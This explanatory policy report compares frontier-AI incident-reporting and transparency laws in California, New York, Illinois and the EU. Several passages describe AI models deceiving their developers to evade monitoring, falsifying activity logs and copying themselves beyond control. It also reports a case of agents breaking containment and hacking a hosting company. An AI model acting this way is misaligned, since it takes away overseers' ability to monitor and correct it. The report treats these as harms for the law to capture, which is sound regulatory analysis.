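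The bill that the Illinois legislature passed, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to publish a summary of their annual audit's findings and a redacted copy of the audit report. They must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can request access to the report, but again "with redactions". This is also easy to misread, and an article in the National Law Review (2026) wrongly says that developers will publish redacted summaries of their audits and share full reports with the state. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* and a second article in the National Law Review describe the state's copy correctly. The bill exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes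 obtain one.

Illinois developers must give auditors the unredacted versions of their published documents, though they may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read the material on site. The audit covers compliance with the whole section that contains the disclosure duties, including the redaction rule. An auditor who finds that a company used "trade secrets" to hide an ordinary test result should therefore report it if the breach is material. The weakness is that the company hires and pays the auditor, although payment can't depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

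The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives officials the most access. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office unredacted copies of their safety frameworks and of a report on each covered model, with an exception for national security law. The public is entitled to less than under the American laws, because signatories need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

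The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 15 May 2026, would move the state towards the Illinois design. It would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would receive unredacted versions of the published documents and report on whether each redaction complied with the Act. The report would also cover whether the developer had followed its framework, where the framework was too vague to check, and whether the developer's statements to the public or to officials contradicted the verifier's findings.

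The New York office and the attorney general could inspect an unredacted copy of the verifier's report on request. They would not gain a right to the unredacted framework, so they could read the verifier's opinion of a redaction without seeing the redacted passage. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing the report. From 2029, companies could use only verifiers accredited by the New York office, which would also make rules on how much access verifiers must have and what they may redact from their summaries.

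The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Internet and Technology. In early August, section 1429, which the bill would renumber, still had its old number, so the bill had not become law. If both houses don't pass it before New York's two-year legislative term ends in December 2026, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January.

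## What developers must report to officials in confidence

All frontier developers must confidentially report critical safety incidents to the state, and large ones must also send it confidential summaries of what they have learned about the dangers of using their own models internally. In California, both go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through one secure portal, according to the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's office must set up its own system. The law firm Davis Polk noted in its analysis of the signed RAISE Act that the office did not yet have a name.

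### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California statute and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) list the same four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
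- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Developers therefore don't have to report the theft of a model's weights to either state unless someone dies or is injured as a result. This applies even if a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the most capable model in the world. Financial losses don't count, so thieves could use the stolen model to empty bank accounts without triggering a report. An injury may come months after the theft, too late for officials to warn likely targets, and the developer may never learn that its stolen model played a part.

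SB 53 uses a looser definition in its whistleblower rules. It also counts weight thefts that lead to property damage or loss, and it covers all foundation models instead of only frontier models. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not add to what the company must report. An engineer whose job is to prevent thefts that would cause only financial loss may be protected as a whistleblower, even though the company would not have to report such a theft.

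Developers must report a loss of control that causes even one injury, but the laws do not define loss of control. A model that copied itself to an outside server and ran there for a month would presumably count, but its developer would not have to report it under this heading if nobody was injured. If a model gave a nurse the wrong dose for a patient, that would probably be an error made under control rather than a loss of control.

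More than $1 billion in property damage also meets the definition of a catastrophic risk, so harm from such a risk does not have to include an injury. The natural reading is that the harm must reach the catastrophic scale, since otherwise the risk has not materialised. On that reading, a developer would not have to report an attack in which a terrorist used its model's expert help to make a nerve agent and killed ten people. An official could argue more broadly that any harm is enough if the attack could have killed hundreds. The New York office could try to settle the question by rule.

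Of the four events, only deception can be reportable before anyone is harmed. The model must deceive its developer, so deceiving a customer or another company does not count. The exception for tests is sensible, because without it a company that tested whether a model would switch off its monitoring would have to report an incident every time the model did so. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so it would not apply if a model falsified its activity logs during a test of its programming skill.

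The company itself would still have to decide whether the falsified logs demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". If it decided they did not, no official would see the evidence.

After OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked the state to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

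### Who reports, and what a report contains

The statute requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, although Davis Polk's summary of this duty mentions only large developers. But a smaller developer that fails to file faces no fine, as with the transparency report.

California also encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold for a frontier model, but New York's Act does not.

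Businesses that use a frontier model have no duty to report. A hospital that sees a licensed model cause an injury can file a report as a member of the public, and so can a security researcher or a victim. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

This arrangement may leave gaps, because harm often happens at a customer's premises, where the developer cannot see it. The EU's Code of Practice tries to address this by requiring signatories to tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report incidents, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies published by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Neither state law has this requirement.

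Both states' reporting systems must ask for four items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer could supply all four in a few lines: "On 3 May, a model we use internally to write software disabled the program that records its actions and inserted false records. We were not testing for this behaviour, and we believe it materially increases the risk that the model could evade our control and cause a catastrophe." An official would not know from this which model was involved, how long the company took to notice, why the model did this or whether the company was still using it.

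The laws set out what the reporting system must include, which does not obviously prevent officials from asking further questions. New York's office is better placed to insist on answers because it has rulemaking power. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list getting sufficient information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks, and they treat how officials should triage that information as undecided.

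A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to. Its first report, perhaps written before anyone understood the cause, could therefore be the only one officials receive. By contrast, Kodama and Chen explain that signatories to the EU code must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures.

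### The deadlines

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours and defines more precisely when that period begins (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). It begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that one has.

When the clock starts can matter as much as the length of the deadline. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers find strong evidence that a model has tampered with its monitoring in a way that would count as an incident, and the company confirms this on 10 March. If the evidence on 1 March was enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the New York report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only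 on 10 March, which would make the report due by 25 March. Even if the clock started on 1 March, the report would not be due until 16 March.

New York's wording joins the two starting points with "or" and does not specify that the earlier one governs, so a company might claim that it could wait for its own formal determination. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the words about reasonable belief with no effect.

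In November, Newsom's expert panel recommended a 48-hour deadline. That would be shorter than New York's, though its effect would also depend on when the 48 hours began.

In both states, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority could be the FBI or a city police department, although Davis Polk's description of the rule as a reduction of the ordinary deadline suggests that the report goes to the same office as other incident reports.

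It is less clear whether the developer must also file the ordinary report. The laws make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a company could argue that the 24-hour disclosure replaces the ordinary report. The better reading is that the developer owes both, because otherwise the state offices could miss the most urgent incidents.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If a developer found that a user had obtained a working recipe for a nerve agent from its model and seemed about to use it, the event would not meet that definition, because nobody would yet have been harmed and the model would not have deceived the developer or escaped its control. The developer would presumably call the police, but neither law would require it to.

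The EU code sets its deadlines by the type of harm. The table applies the three sets of rules to imaginary incidents, using the EU deadlines that Kodama and Chen list. In each incident, the model did not deceive its developer and no imminent danger triggered the 24-hour rule.

| Incident | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal a model's weights, and nobody suffers an injury | No report required | No report required | 5 days |
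| A model's cyberattack seriously disrupts a power grid, causing $200 million in damage and no injuries | No report required | No report required | 2 days |
| A developer loses control of a model, and one person dies | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the code's safety and security chapter. EU officials could therefore receive a report of a theft from a San Francisco company that the company had no duty to report to California.

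### Internal-use summaries

AI companies often use a new model internally before they sell access to it. Their employees may have it write software, run experiments or help train its successor, and it may need broad access to the company's systems. With that access, the model might be able to interfere with the company's monitoring or help someone steal its weights.

Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. These summaries can cover unreleased models that the public doesn't know exist. If a company used a model internally for a year and then abandoned it, the summaries might be the only account of its dangers to leave the company.

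Neither law lists what an internal-use summary must contain. A transparency report must at least cover the results of the assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators, but a summary does not expressly have to identify the model, describe the tests or explain what safeguards the company applied. "We assessed two models that we use internally and found the risk acceptable" is arguably a summary. The ban on materially false or misleading statements should apply to what companies tell officials, so it would bar that sentence if the company's own tests had shown the opposite. But the company can withhold the assessment itself, and neither law expressly entitles the receiving office to ask for it.

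The duty also applies only if the company has made an assessment. A company must carry out the tests it promises in its framework, but one that promises little may have little to summarise. The laws do not require a company to tell officials that it made no assessments in a given period, so an official who receives nothing may not know whether the company had nothing to send or failed to send it.

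By default, summaries are due every three months. In California, the developer can set another "reasonable" schedule and inform OES in writing. The statute does not require OES to agree, although Kodama and Chen describe such a schedule as "arranged with OES". If a company decided to file once a year and the state thought that unreasonable, the attorney general would probably have to challenge it in court. In New York, the developer can only request another schedule, which takes effect only if the office agrees. A company that wants the same schedule in both states will need New York's approval, so the New York office could indirectly determine how often OES receives the company's summaries.

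A quarterly summary can reach the state weeks after engineers start using a model. For example, a company might finish testing a model in the second week of January, give it to 2,000 engineers in February and send its summary at the end of March. Neither law requires the company to inform the state before this use begins.

Both offices must review the incident reports that developers file, but the laws do not expressly require them to review these summaries. California's legislative findings say that incident reporting helps the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", while the equivalent finding in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions only monitoring. Neither law specifies what officials should do if a summary is alarming.

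### Who may read the filings inside each agency

Both laws exempt the two kinds of filing from public-records requests and restrict which officials can read reports about internal use. California requires its Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel with "a specific need to know the information". The New York State Senate's text requires "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to personnel "authorized to know" it.

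California's wording is stricter in two ways. It requires necessary precautions, which may be expensive or inconvenient, whereas New York's office must only take reasonable ones and can weigh expense and inconvenience. California's requirement of a specific need to know also implies that each reader's work requires the information. New York's office could apparently authorise a whole team in advance, including people who might never need a particular summary.

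The difference may be small in practice, since a careful agency would probably restrict access to the same few people under either rule. It could matter if someone leaked a summary and the company claimed that too many officials had seen it. Looser access could also help an official who compares summaries from several companies notice a pattern that someone cleared to read only one would miss.

These rules protect "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". That phrase clearly covers the summaries and probably covers reports of incidents during internal use, which developers must identify as such. It does not appear to cover an incident report about a model that customers were using, so the offices have more freedom to decide which of their employees can read it. The laws do not require particular security measures, such as encryption or a record of who opened each file, and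 their penalties do not apply to officials who mishandle a report.

### When a federal report can replace a state one

Both laws include a way to spare developers from reporting the same incident to several governments under different rules. Either state's office can adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to the state.

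A developer that wants to follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's rules declares this to the state office. It then complies with the state's rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates state law. Because a guidance document can qualify, a voluntary federal guideline could become binding on a developer that chooses this option. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions, for example because a new administration weakened it.

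New York requires developers that use the substitute to send their federal incident reports to its office and to federal authorities at the same time. California has no such requirement. If OES designated a federal standard, a company could report an incident to a federal agency alone, and OES would learn of it only if that agency or the company chose to share the report. OES could avoid this by not designating any standard, since the law doesn't require it to.

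The substitute does not cover internal-use summaries in either state. Davis Polk noted that no federal standard for reporting these incidents existed, so the substitute is theoretical for now.

### New York's disclosure statement

New York also requires a filing that California does not. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50% or more. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model changes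 owners. They also share the cost of running the office. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The public list of filers will leave out the contact details.

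## Exemptions from public-records requests, and how information can still get out

Both laws exempt the confidential reports from public-records requests, but this only means that government agencies don't have to hand them over when someone asks. Officials can still pass many of the reports to other parts of government, judges can order people to produce them, and a company can publish what it likes about its own incidents. Employees may take concerns to certain officials, but neither law protects them if they go to the press.

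### What the exemptions cover

Section 22757.13(f) of California's Business and Professions Code exempts three kinds of reports from the California Public Records Act: incident reports submitted to OES, reports of internal-use assessments, and reports that certain employees make under SB 53's whistleblower rules. The public can also report incidents to OES under the same section, so the exemption should cover a researcher's report as well as a company's.

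If a company warns a city's police of an imminent danger, the police can't use SB 53's exemption to withhold the warning, because the company did not submit it to OES. The exemption also doesn't mention documents that OES writes itself, such as an analyst's memo on the cause of an incident. A New York law other than the RAISE Act has a broader exemption for cybersecurity incident reports. According to the text on the New York State Senate's website, that exemption also covers reviews, recommendations and any information used to prepare them.

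The RAISE Act has two exemptions. Section 1422(6) covers incident reports and reports of internal-use assessments, and section 1422(5) covers any report that the New York office passes to another governmental entity. Neither mentions employees' reports, because the Act has no whistleblower provision.

California's constitution requires the Legislature to make a finding that justifies such a limit on public access, and Section 6 of SB 53 contains that finding. It says that releasing the contents of the three kinds of report might endanger the public or hamper officials' response to an incident. The finding does not mention trade secrets, so the state's formal reason for secrecy is safety.

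A requester could argue that this reason doesn't justify withholding a whole report, since the date of an incident or the name of the company will seldom endanger anyone, but the text of the exemption covers the whole report. The requester would have a better chance in a doubtful case, such as the analyst's memo. The First Amendment Coalition's *California Public Records Act Primer* (2023), a handbook by a nonprofit that campaigns for open government, points out that the constitution requires courts to read limits on access narrowly. Under SB 53, courts are supposed to interpret the act liberally, but a statute can't override the constitution.

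### New York's cross-reference

New York's exemption clause appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send them to the state is in section 1422(2). SB 53 puts this duty in its transparency section, which its exemption correctly cites. New York moved the duty to its reporting section, apparently without updating the reference.

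A requester could argue that section 1421 requires no such report, so the clause exempts nothing. A court would probably reject that argument, because courts avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect, and section 1422 requires the office to let companies submit the summaries confidentially. Another possible reading is that the clause refers to assessments a company carries out under its framework, since section 1421 requires the framework to describe how the company assesses the risk of internal use.

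That second reading leaves a small gap. A company must send the state a summary of "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, including one its staff made outside the framework. The exemption, read literally, might not cover a summary of an assessment made outside it. The New York office couldn't fix this by rule, because this ground for refusing a records request requires a statute that exempts the record. Justia's *Public availability of information*, a copy of a New York transport safety board's disclosure rule, lists that ground alongside personal privacy and trade secrets. The legislature could close the gap by changing one number. Until then, the trade-secret exemption would probably protect the most sensitive parts of such a summary, and companies can avoid the problem by bringing all their internal-use assessments under their frameworks.

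### What ordinary exemptions would have protected anyway

California law already protected some of this material. Counsel Stack's *California § 7923.600* (2026) lets the state withhold records of complaints to, and investigations by, the attorney general and OES. An employee's report to the attorney general would almost certainly have been exempt as a complaint, and a member of the public's report to OES probably would have been too.

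A developer's own incident report is harder to fit into that exemption, because a company that reports itself is not obviously making a complaint. A document also does not become part of an exempt investigation just because officials might use it in one. According to the First Amendment Coalition's handbook, other material in an agency's files is exempt only when the prospect of enforcement is "concrete and definite". The handbook cites a 1971 case, *Uribe v. Howie*, in which a court refused to exempt a county commissioner's report on pesticide spraying. Officials could have used the report for enforcement, but nobody had created it for that purpose and no proceeding was in prospect. A court might also have refused to exempt a company's routine notice that a model had deceived its monitoring.

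OES would then have needed other grounds. The trade-secret exemption could have protected the company's monitoring methods, though probably not the fact that the model had evaded them. California also has a catch-all exemption that lets an agency withhold a record if, in the particular case, the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the public interest in disclosure. OES could plausibly have met this test in the week after an incident, while the weakness could still be exploited. Its case would have been much weaker three years later, after the company had fixed the problem and retired the model.

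Even when a claim under these rules succeeds, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so a requester might have received an incident report with two paragraphs blacked out. The agency must normally respond within 10 days and can extend that by 14 days in unusual circumstances, so OES would have had to make these judgments while an incident was still unfolding.

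The special exemption mainly adds certainty for companies and spares officials from weighing each sentence of a report. But a judge can no longer order a report's release because the public has a strong interest in it. The exemption has no expiry date, so unless lawmakers change it, it will still apply in 2047 to a report about a 2027 incident.

### Passing reports to other officials

The two states have different rules on sharing reports within government.

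| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who may share | OES or the attorney general | The New York office |
| What they may share | Incident reports and covered employees' reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| With whom | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities |
| Secrecy | They "shall strongly consider" the risks | The office "may consider, at its discretion" the risks |

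Both laws list the same risks to consider, which are risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. California officials must weigh them before sharing a report but can still share it. New York's office can ignore them and may instead consider matters such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies. It must consider sending reports and summaries to the state's attorney general where appropriate.

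California's list leaves out internal-use summaries. The need-to-know rule for these summaries does not require readers to work for OES, so an investigator in the attorney general's office might qualify. But the omission looks deliberate, and a cautious OES lawyer would probably advise against sharing a summary outside the office. Officials who suspected a summary was misleading might have to ask the attorney general to investigate without being able to show why.

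New York's phrase "other governmental entities" is not limited to the state's own agencies, so the office could apparently send an internal-use summary to a federal agency or to California, and perhaps to a foreign regulator. OES might receive such a summary from New York even though it is unclear whether OES could send one to New York.

A report may lose some protection once officials share it with another government body, and neither law requires them to tell the company when they do. A state legislature can't exempt records from the federal Freedom of Information Act, so a federal agency that received a report could withhold it only under federal exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential business information. SB 53 exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act, but the First Amendment Coalition notes that the California Legislature is subject to a separate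 open-records law. If OES sent a report to a legislative committee, the committee would need a ground under that law to withhold it.

Sharing exempt information can also affect OES's own right to withhold it, since a California agency that intentionally discloses such information may lose the exemption. The waiver rule reproduced by Counsel Stack does not apply to disclosure to a government agency that agrees to keep the material confidential, so OES has good reason to get that agreement in writing before it sends anything.

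OES may be able to tell the public itself. According to the coalition's handbook, California agencies can generally release exempt records unless another law forbids it. The need-to-know rule would stop OES from publishing anything related to internal use, but no similar rule expressly covers an incident involving a model that customers were using. The company would argue that the law's list of permitted recipients implicitly excludes everyone else, and it might sue if the release revealed a trade secret. A short public warning without technical details would carry less legal risk than releasing the report.

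### Annual reports

Each state must also produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents, California from 1 January 2027 and New York from 1 January 2028. The reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that another law forbids officials to disclose.

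The first California report may not appear in January 2027. SB 53 requires OES to produce its report "beginning" on 1 January 2027, whereas the Department of Technology must make its recommendations "on or before" that date, which suggests that OES can finish later in the year. The report will cover only incidents that OES has reviewed, so an incident reported to OES shortly before publication may have to wait for the next report.

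Both laws require officials to send these reports to the governor and legislators, but neither expressly requires officials to publish them. The exemptions don't cover the reports, so anyone should be able to get a copy through a public-records request.

California's report on incidents need not mention internal-use summaries. The attorney general must produce a second annual report, on what covered employees have disclosed, which must also leave out information that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. New York's report could be much fuller. The New York State Senate's text also requires it to include recommended changes to the Act and any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use the last item to describe what it had learned from internal-use summaries, and the words "anonymized and aggregated" apply only to the item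 on incidents.

Incidents are hard to anonymise because so few companies could have had them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. Other counts are higher but still small. New York's public list of large developers will help readers guess which company had an incident.

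Suppose there are five covered companies and OES reports one incident during the year. An outsider who guesses at random has a one in five chance of naming the company that reported it. Staff at the other four can rule out their own company, so their chance is one in four. Any further detail makes the guess easier. If the report adds that the model was writing software for internal use, and one company announced stricter monitoring of its internal coding models that spring, most informed readers will conclude that the incident happened there.

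Statistical agencies often withhold counts below some minimum so that the counts don't identify anyone. OES could do the same, but if companies report only one or two incidents a year, a minimum of three would leave no counts to publish. It could combine several years, which would make the information old, or combine companies' reports with the public's, which would make it hard to interpret. A report of zero incidents would identify nobody and still be informative, since it would apply to every company.

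Strict anonymization may leave little information in the annual reports, but including more detail may in effect identify the company. Neither statute specifies which approach officials should prefer. New York's office could set a policy by rule. OES has no general rulemaking power under SB 53, but it could adopt an informal practice.

### Courts and companies' own announcements

Information exempt from public-records requests can still come out in a lawsuit, because a complaint is normally a public document. If the attorney general sued a company for filing an incident report three weeks late, the complaint would have to describe the incident at least in outline, though the company could ask the judge to seal the details. Public access to California court files depends on constitutional principles, case law and the courts' own rules, not on the Public Records Act.

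Private lawsuits could bring out more information. New York's Act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, and SB 53 reserves its civil penalties for the attorney general, but both preserve people's rights under other laws. Someone injured by a model could sue the company for negligence and demand its copy of the incident report in discovery. An exemption from public-records requests does not protect a document from such demands, though the company would probably ask the judge to restrict who could read it. Getting the copy held by OES would be harder, because California law lets agencies withhold official information they received in confidence unless a judge decides that justice requires disclosure.

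The company can also publish its own account at any time, since the duty of confidentiality falls on the state. It might do so to warn other developers or because it expects a leak. It can choose which facts to include, as long as the account is not materially misleading. The confidential report can help officials enforce that limit. If a blog post described a minor logging fault and the report to OES described a model that had deliberately falsified its logs, officials who read both could refer the matter to the attorney general.

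### Employees

SB 53 protects some employees who disclose information about AI risks. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for disclosing information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

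The list of people to whom employees can make protected disclosures doesn't include newspapers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even if danger is imminent, and that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The ban on contracts that prevent disclosures covers only the same recipients, so a company could still use a non-disclosure agreement against an engineer who called a reporter.

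Employees outside the covered group have narrower rights. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, and SB 53 leaves that protection intact. It would protect a marketing manager who learned that the company had failed to report an incident and told the attorney general or OES. It would not apply if the company had broken no law and the manager only thought its model was dangerous. Contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models, generally have neither this protection nor SB 53's.

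Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported for the San Francisco Public Press that early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer who blew the whistle, and that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this group. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told him that companies feared losing trade secrets and that protecting too many people would invite abuse. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, objected that employees would now need "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger was large enough to report.

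Rosenberg has a point about the threshold. An employee who expects a model to kill 40 people in one incident is not clearly protected, unless the company has also broken the law. SB 53 does protect a covered employee who reports a danger, and a danger exists before anyone is hurt, so a comparison in Winshell's article goes too far in listing the law as giving no protection before harm occurs.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously through an internal channel. The company must update the person who reported a concern every month and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter, except any the employee has accused. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the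 same way anyway. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which the institute considers too small to deter companies this large.

New York relies on its general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, to protect employees. In some ways this is broader than California's protection. According to the New York State Senate's text, it covers disclosures to a supervisor or a public body about anything the employee reasonably believes breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* defines employees to include former employees and individual contractors. However, employees must generally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to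 a public body, according to *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025). The press is not a public body, so section 740 does not protect a disclosure to a reporter either.

New York's broader law is unlikely to help most people who build frontier models for the large Californian companies, because they work in California, but it matters for staff in those companies' New York offices. Unless a New Yorker filed a complaint as an incident report with the state's office, it would lack the special public-records exemption that California gives covered employees' reports, and the agency that received it would have to rely on ordinary exemptions to withhold it.

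### An example from March 2027 to January 2028

A hypothetical large frontier developer has staff in San Francisco and New York who use an unreleased model to write software. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the company establishes that, outside any test, the model has been falsifying the logs of its actions in a way that qualifies as a critical safety incident. Nobody is hurt and no harm is imminent, so the 24-hour rule does not apply. The company stops using the model while it investigates.

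| Date | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2027, 9 a.m. | New York's 72 hours end | The New York office |
| 16 March | California's 15 days end | OES |
| 31 March | The company sends its quarterly internal-use summaries, including its assessment of this model | Both offices |
| 12 April | The company adopts stricter rules for monitoring internal models, a material change to its framework | Nobody outside the company has to know yet |
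| 12 May | The company's 30 days to publish the new framework end | The public, but only the change and its justification |
| January 2028 or later | The states produce their annual reports | Governors and legislators, and anyone who obtains a copy |

The New York deadline applies only because the company has a New York office. If the company had kept the model entirely outside the state, the RAISE Act would not apply to it, and 16 March would be the first deadline.

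Suppose a reporter hears a rumour and, on 19 March, asks OES for the incident report. OES would normally have to respond by 29 March and could refuse by citing section 22757.13(f). In New York, the office could also refuse the request, but it would have to consider whether to send the report to the attorney general.

Suppose the company misses the California deadline. Because that breaks the law, an engineer who knows about it could report it to the attorney general on 17 March with legal protection. The engineer's report would also be exempt from public-records requests. If the engineer called the reporter instead, the story might appear the next day, but the engineer could be fired and have no claim under SB 53.

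On 12 May, the public could read that the company now checks its internal models' logs against an independent record. The company might justify the change by saying it had reviewed its monitoring and found ways to improve it. Whether that explanation would be misleading without a mention of the incident is debatable. The law requires the company to justify the change but doesn't expressly require it to name the event that prompted the change.

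If the company released the model in September, its transparency report might mention the falsified logs, but the law does not require the report to include incidents. If the company never released the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report for it.

The incident should appear in the 2028 annual reports, as long as officials have reviewed it by then. New York's 2028 report would be the state's first. California's would be its second if OES produces the first early in 2027, but if OES takes until the autumn, the incident could appear in that first report. Either state's report might mention that one developer reported a model that deceived its monitoring during internal use. A reader who remembered the change of 12 May could probably guess the developer, but would still not know what the model had done or how long it had gone unnoticed.

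## The case for publication

In the March 2027 example, a model falsifies its own logs, and the public sees only a revised framework two months later. Supporters of publication object mainly because they doubt that a few state officials can do all the checking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of their argument. This expert report shaped SB 53, although it endorses no particular bill.

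### Who does the checking

The case for publication begins with the limits of the state offices. OES mainly responds to disasters, and New York is setting up its office from scratch. Reviewing reports properly is also expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents. California's programme should cost far less, because CISA's covers critical infrastructure nationwide. Several people who commented on a draft of the report also doubted that the state had the technical expertise to regulate AI.

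According to the report, policy "should often prioritize public-facing transparency" because citizens, journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice the harm a technology does. Others have their own reasons to check what developers publish. A rival's engineers know which safety tests are easy to pass. A bank that plans to run a model on its own network can ask why the developer's summary of its cyber tests is two sentences long, and an investor can ask what a lawsuit would cost.

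Outside researchers matter most in this account because they can test a released model themselves and compare the results with what the developer published. The report estimates that thousands of people are willing to do this, far more than any company employs or hires for this work, and they do not depend on the developer for their pay.

Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so outside researchers may need a developer's permission to test its models. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor" to protect such research. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides one. A researcher who doubts a claim in a transparency report could still lose access to the model for testing that claim.

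The argument is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, because nobody outside can run them. But publication would still let the company's own staff check its claims. Most employees will presumably never see the internal-use summary that their company sends to the state, so they can't catch errors in it. If the company had to publish even a redacted version, thousands of employees could compare it with what they see at work.

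### Promises made in public

Published documents also let readers compare companies. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they had made public. On average, they scored 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce them and 15% for a model's effects once people were using it. Bommasani and colleagues use the index as their main evidence of how little the industry disclosed. The scores date from before SB 53, when most disclosure was voluntary.

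Researchers could not produce a similar index of internal-use summaries. An official who reads five of them might see that one company tests far less than the others, but in California that official could not tell the public, and perhaps not even another state agency.

A public promise is also harder to break. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, pointed out in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to test their models and adopt safety protocols. He presented the bill as turning those commitments into law and helping to "establish a level playing field". A company that could once have quietly abandoned such a promise must now publish the change and a reason for it.

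The fines are too small to be much of an incentive, so the argument relies on publicity. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top", in which a company that falls behind on safety attracts scrutiny and loses ground to more careful competitors. This could happen if large customers consider catastrophic risk when they choose a supplier, but the report offers no direct evidence that they do. The argument also assumes that someone verifies what companies publish. Otherwise, the company with the best-written framework may benefit most, even if it isn't the safest.

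### What voters can see

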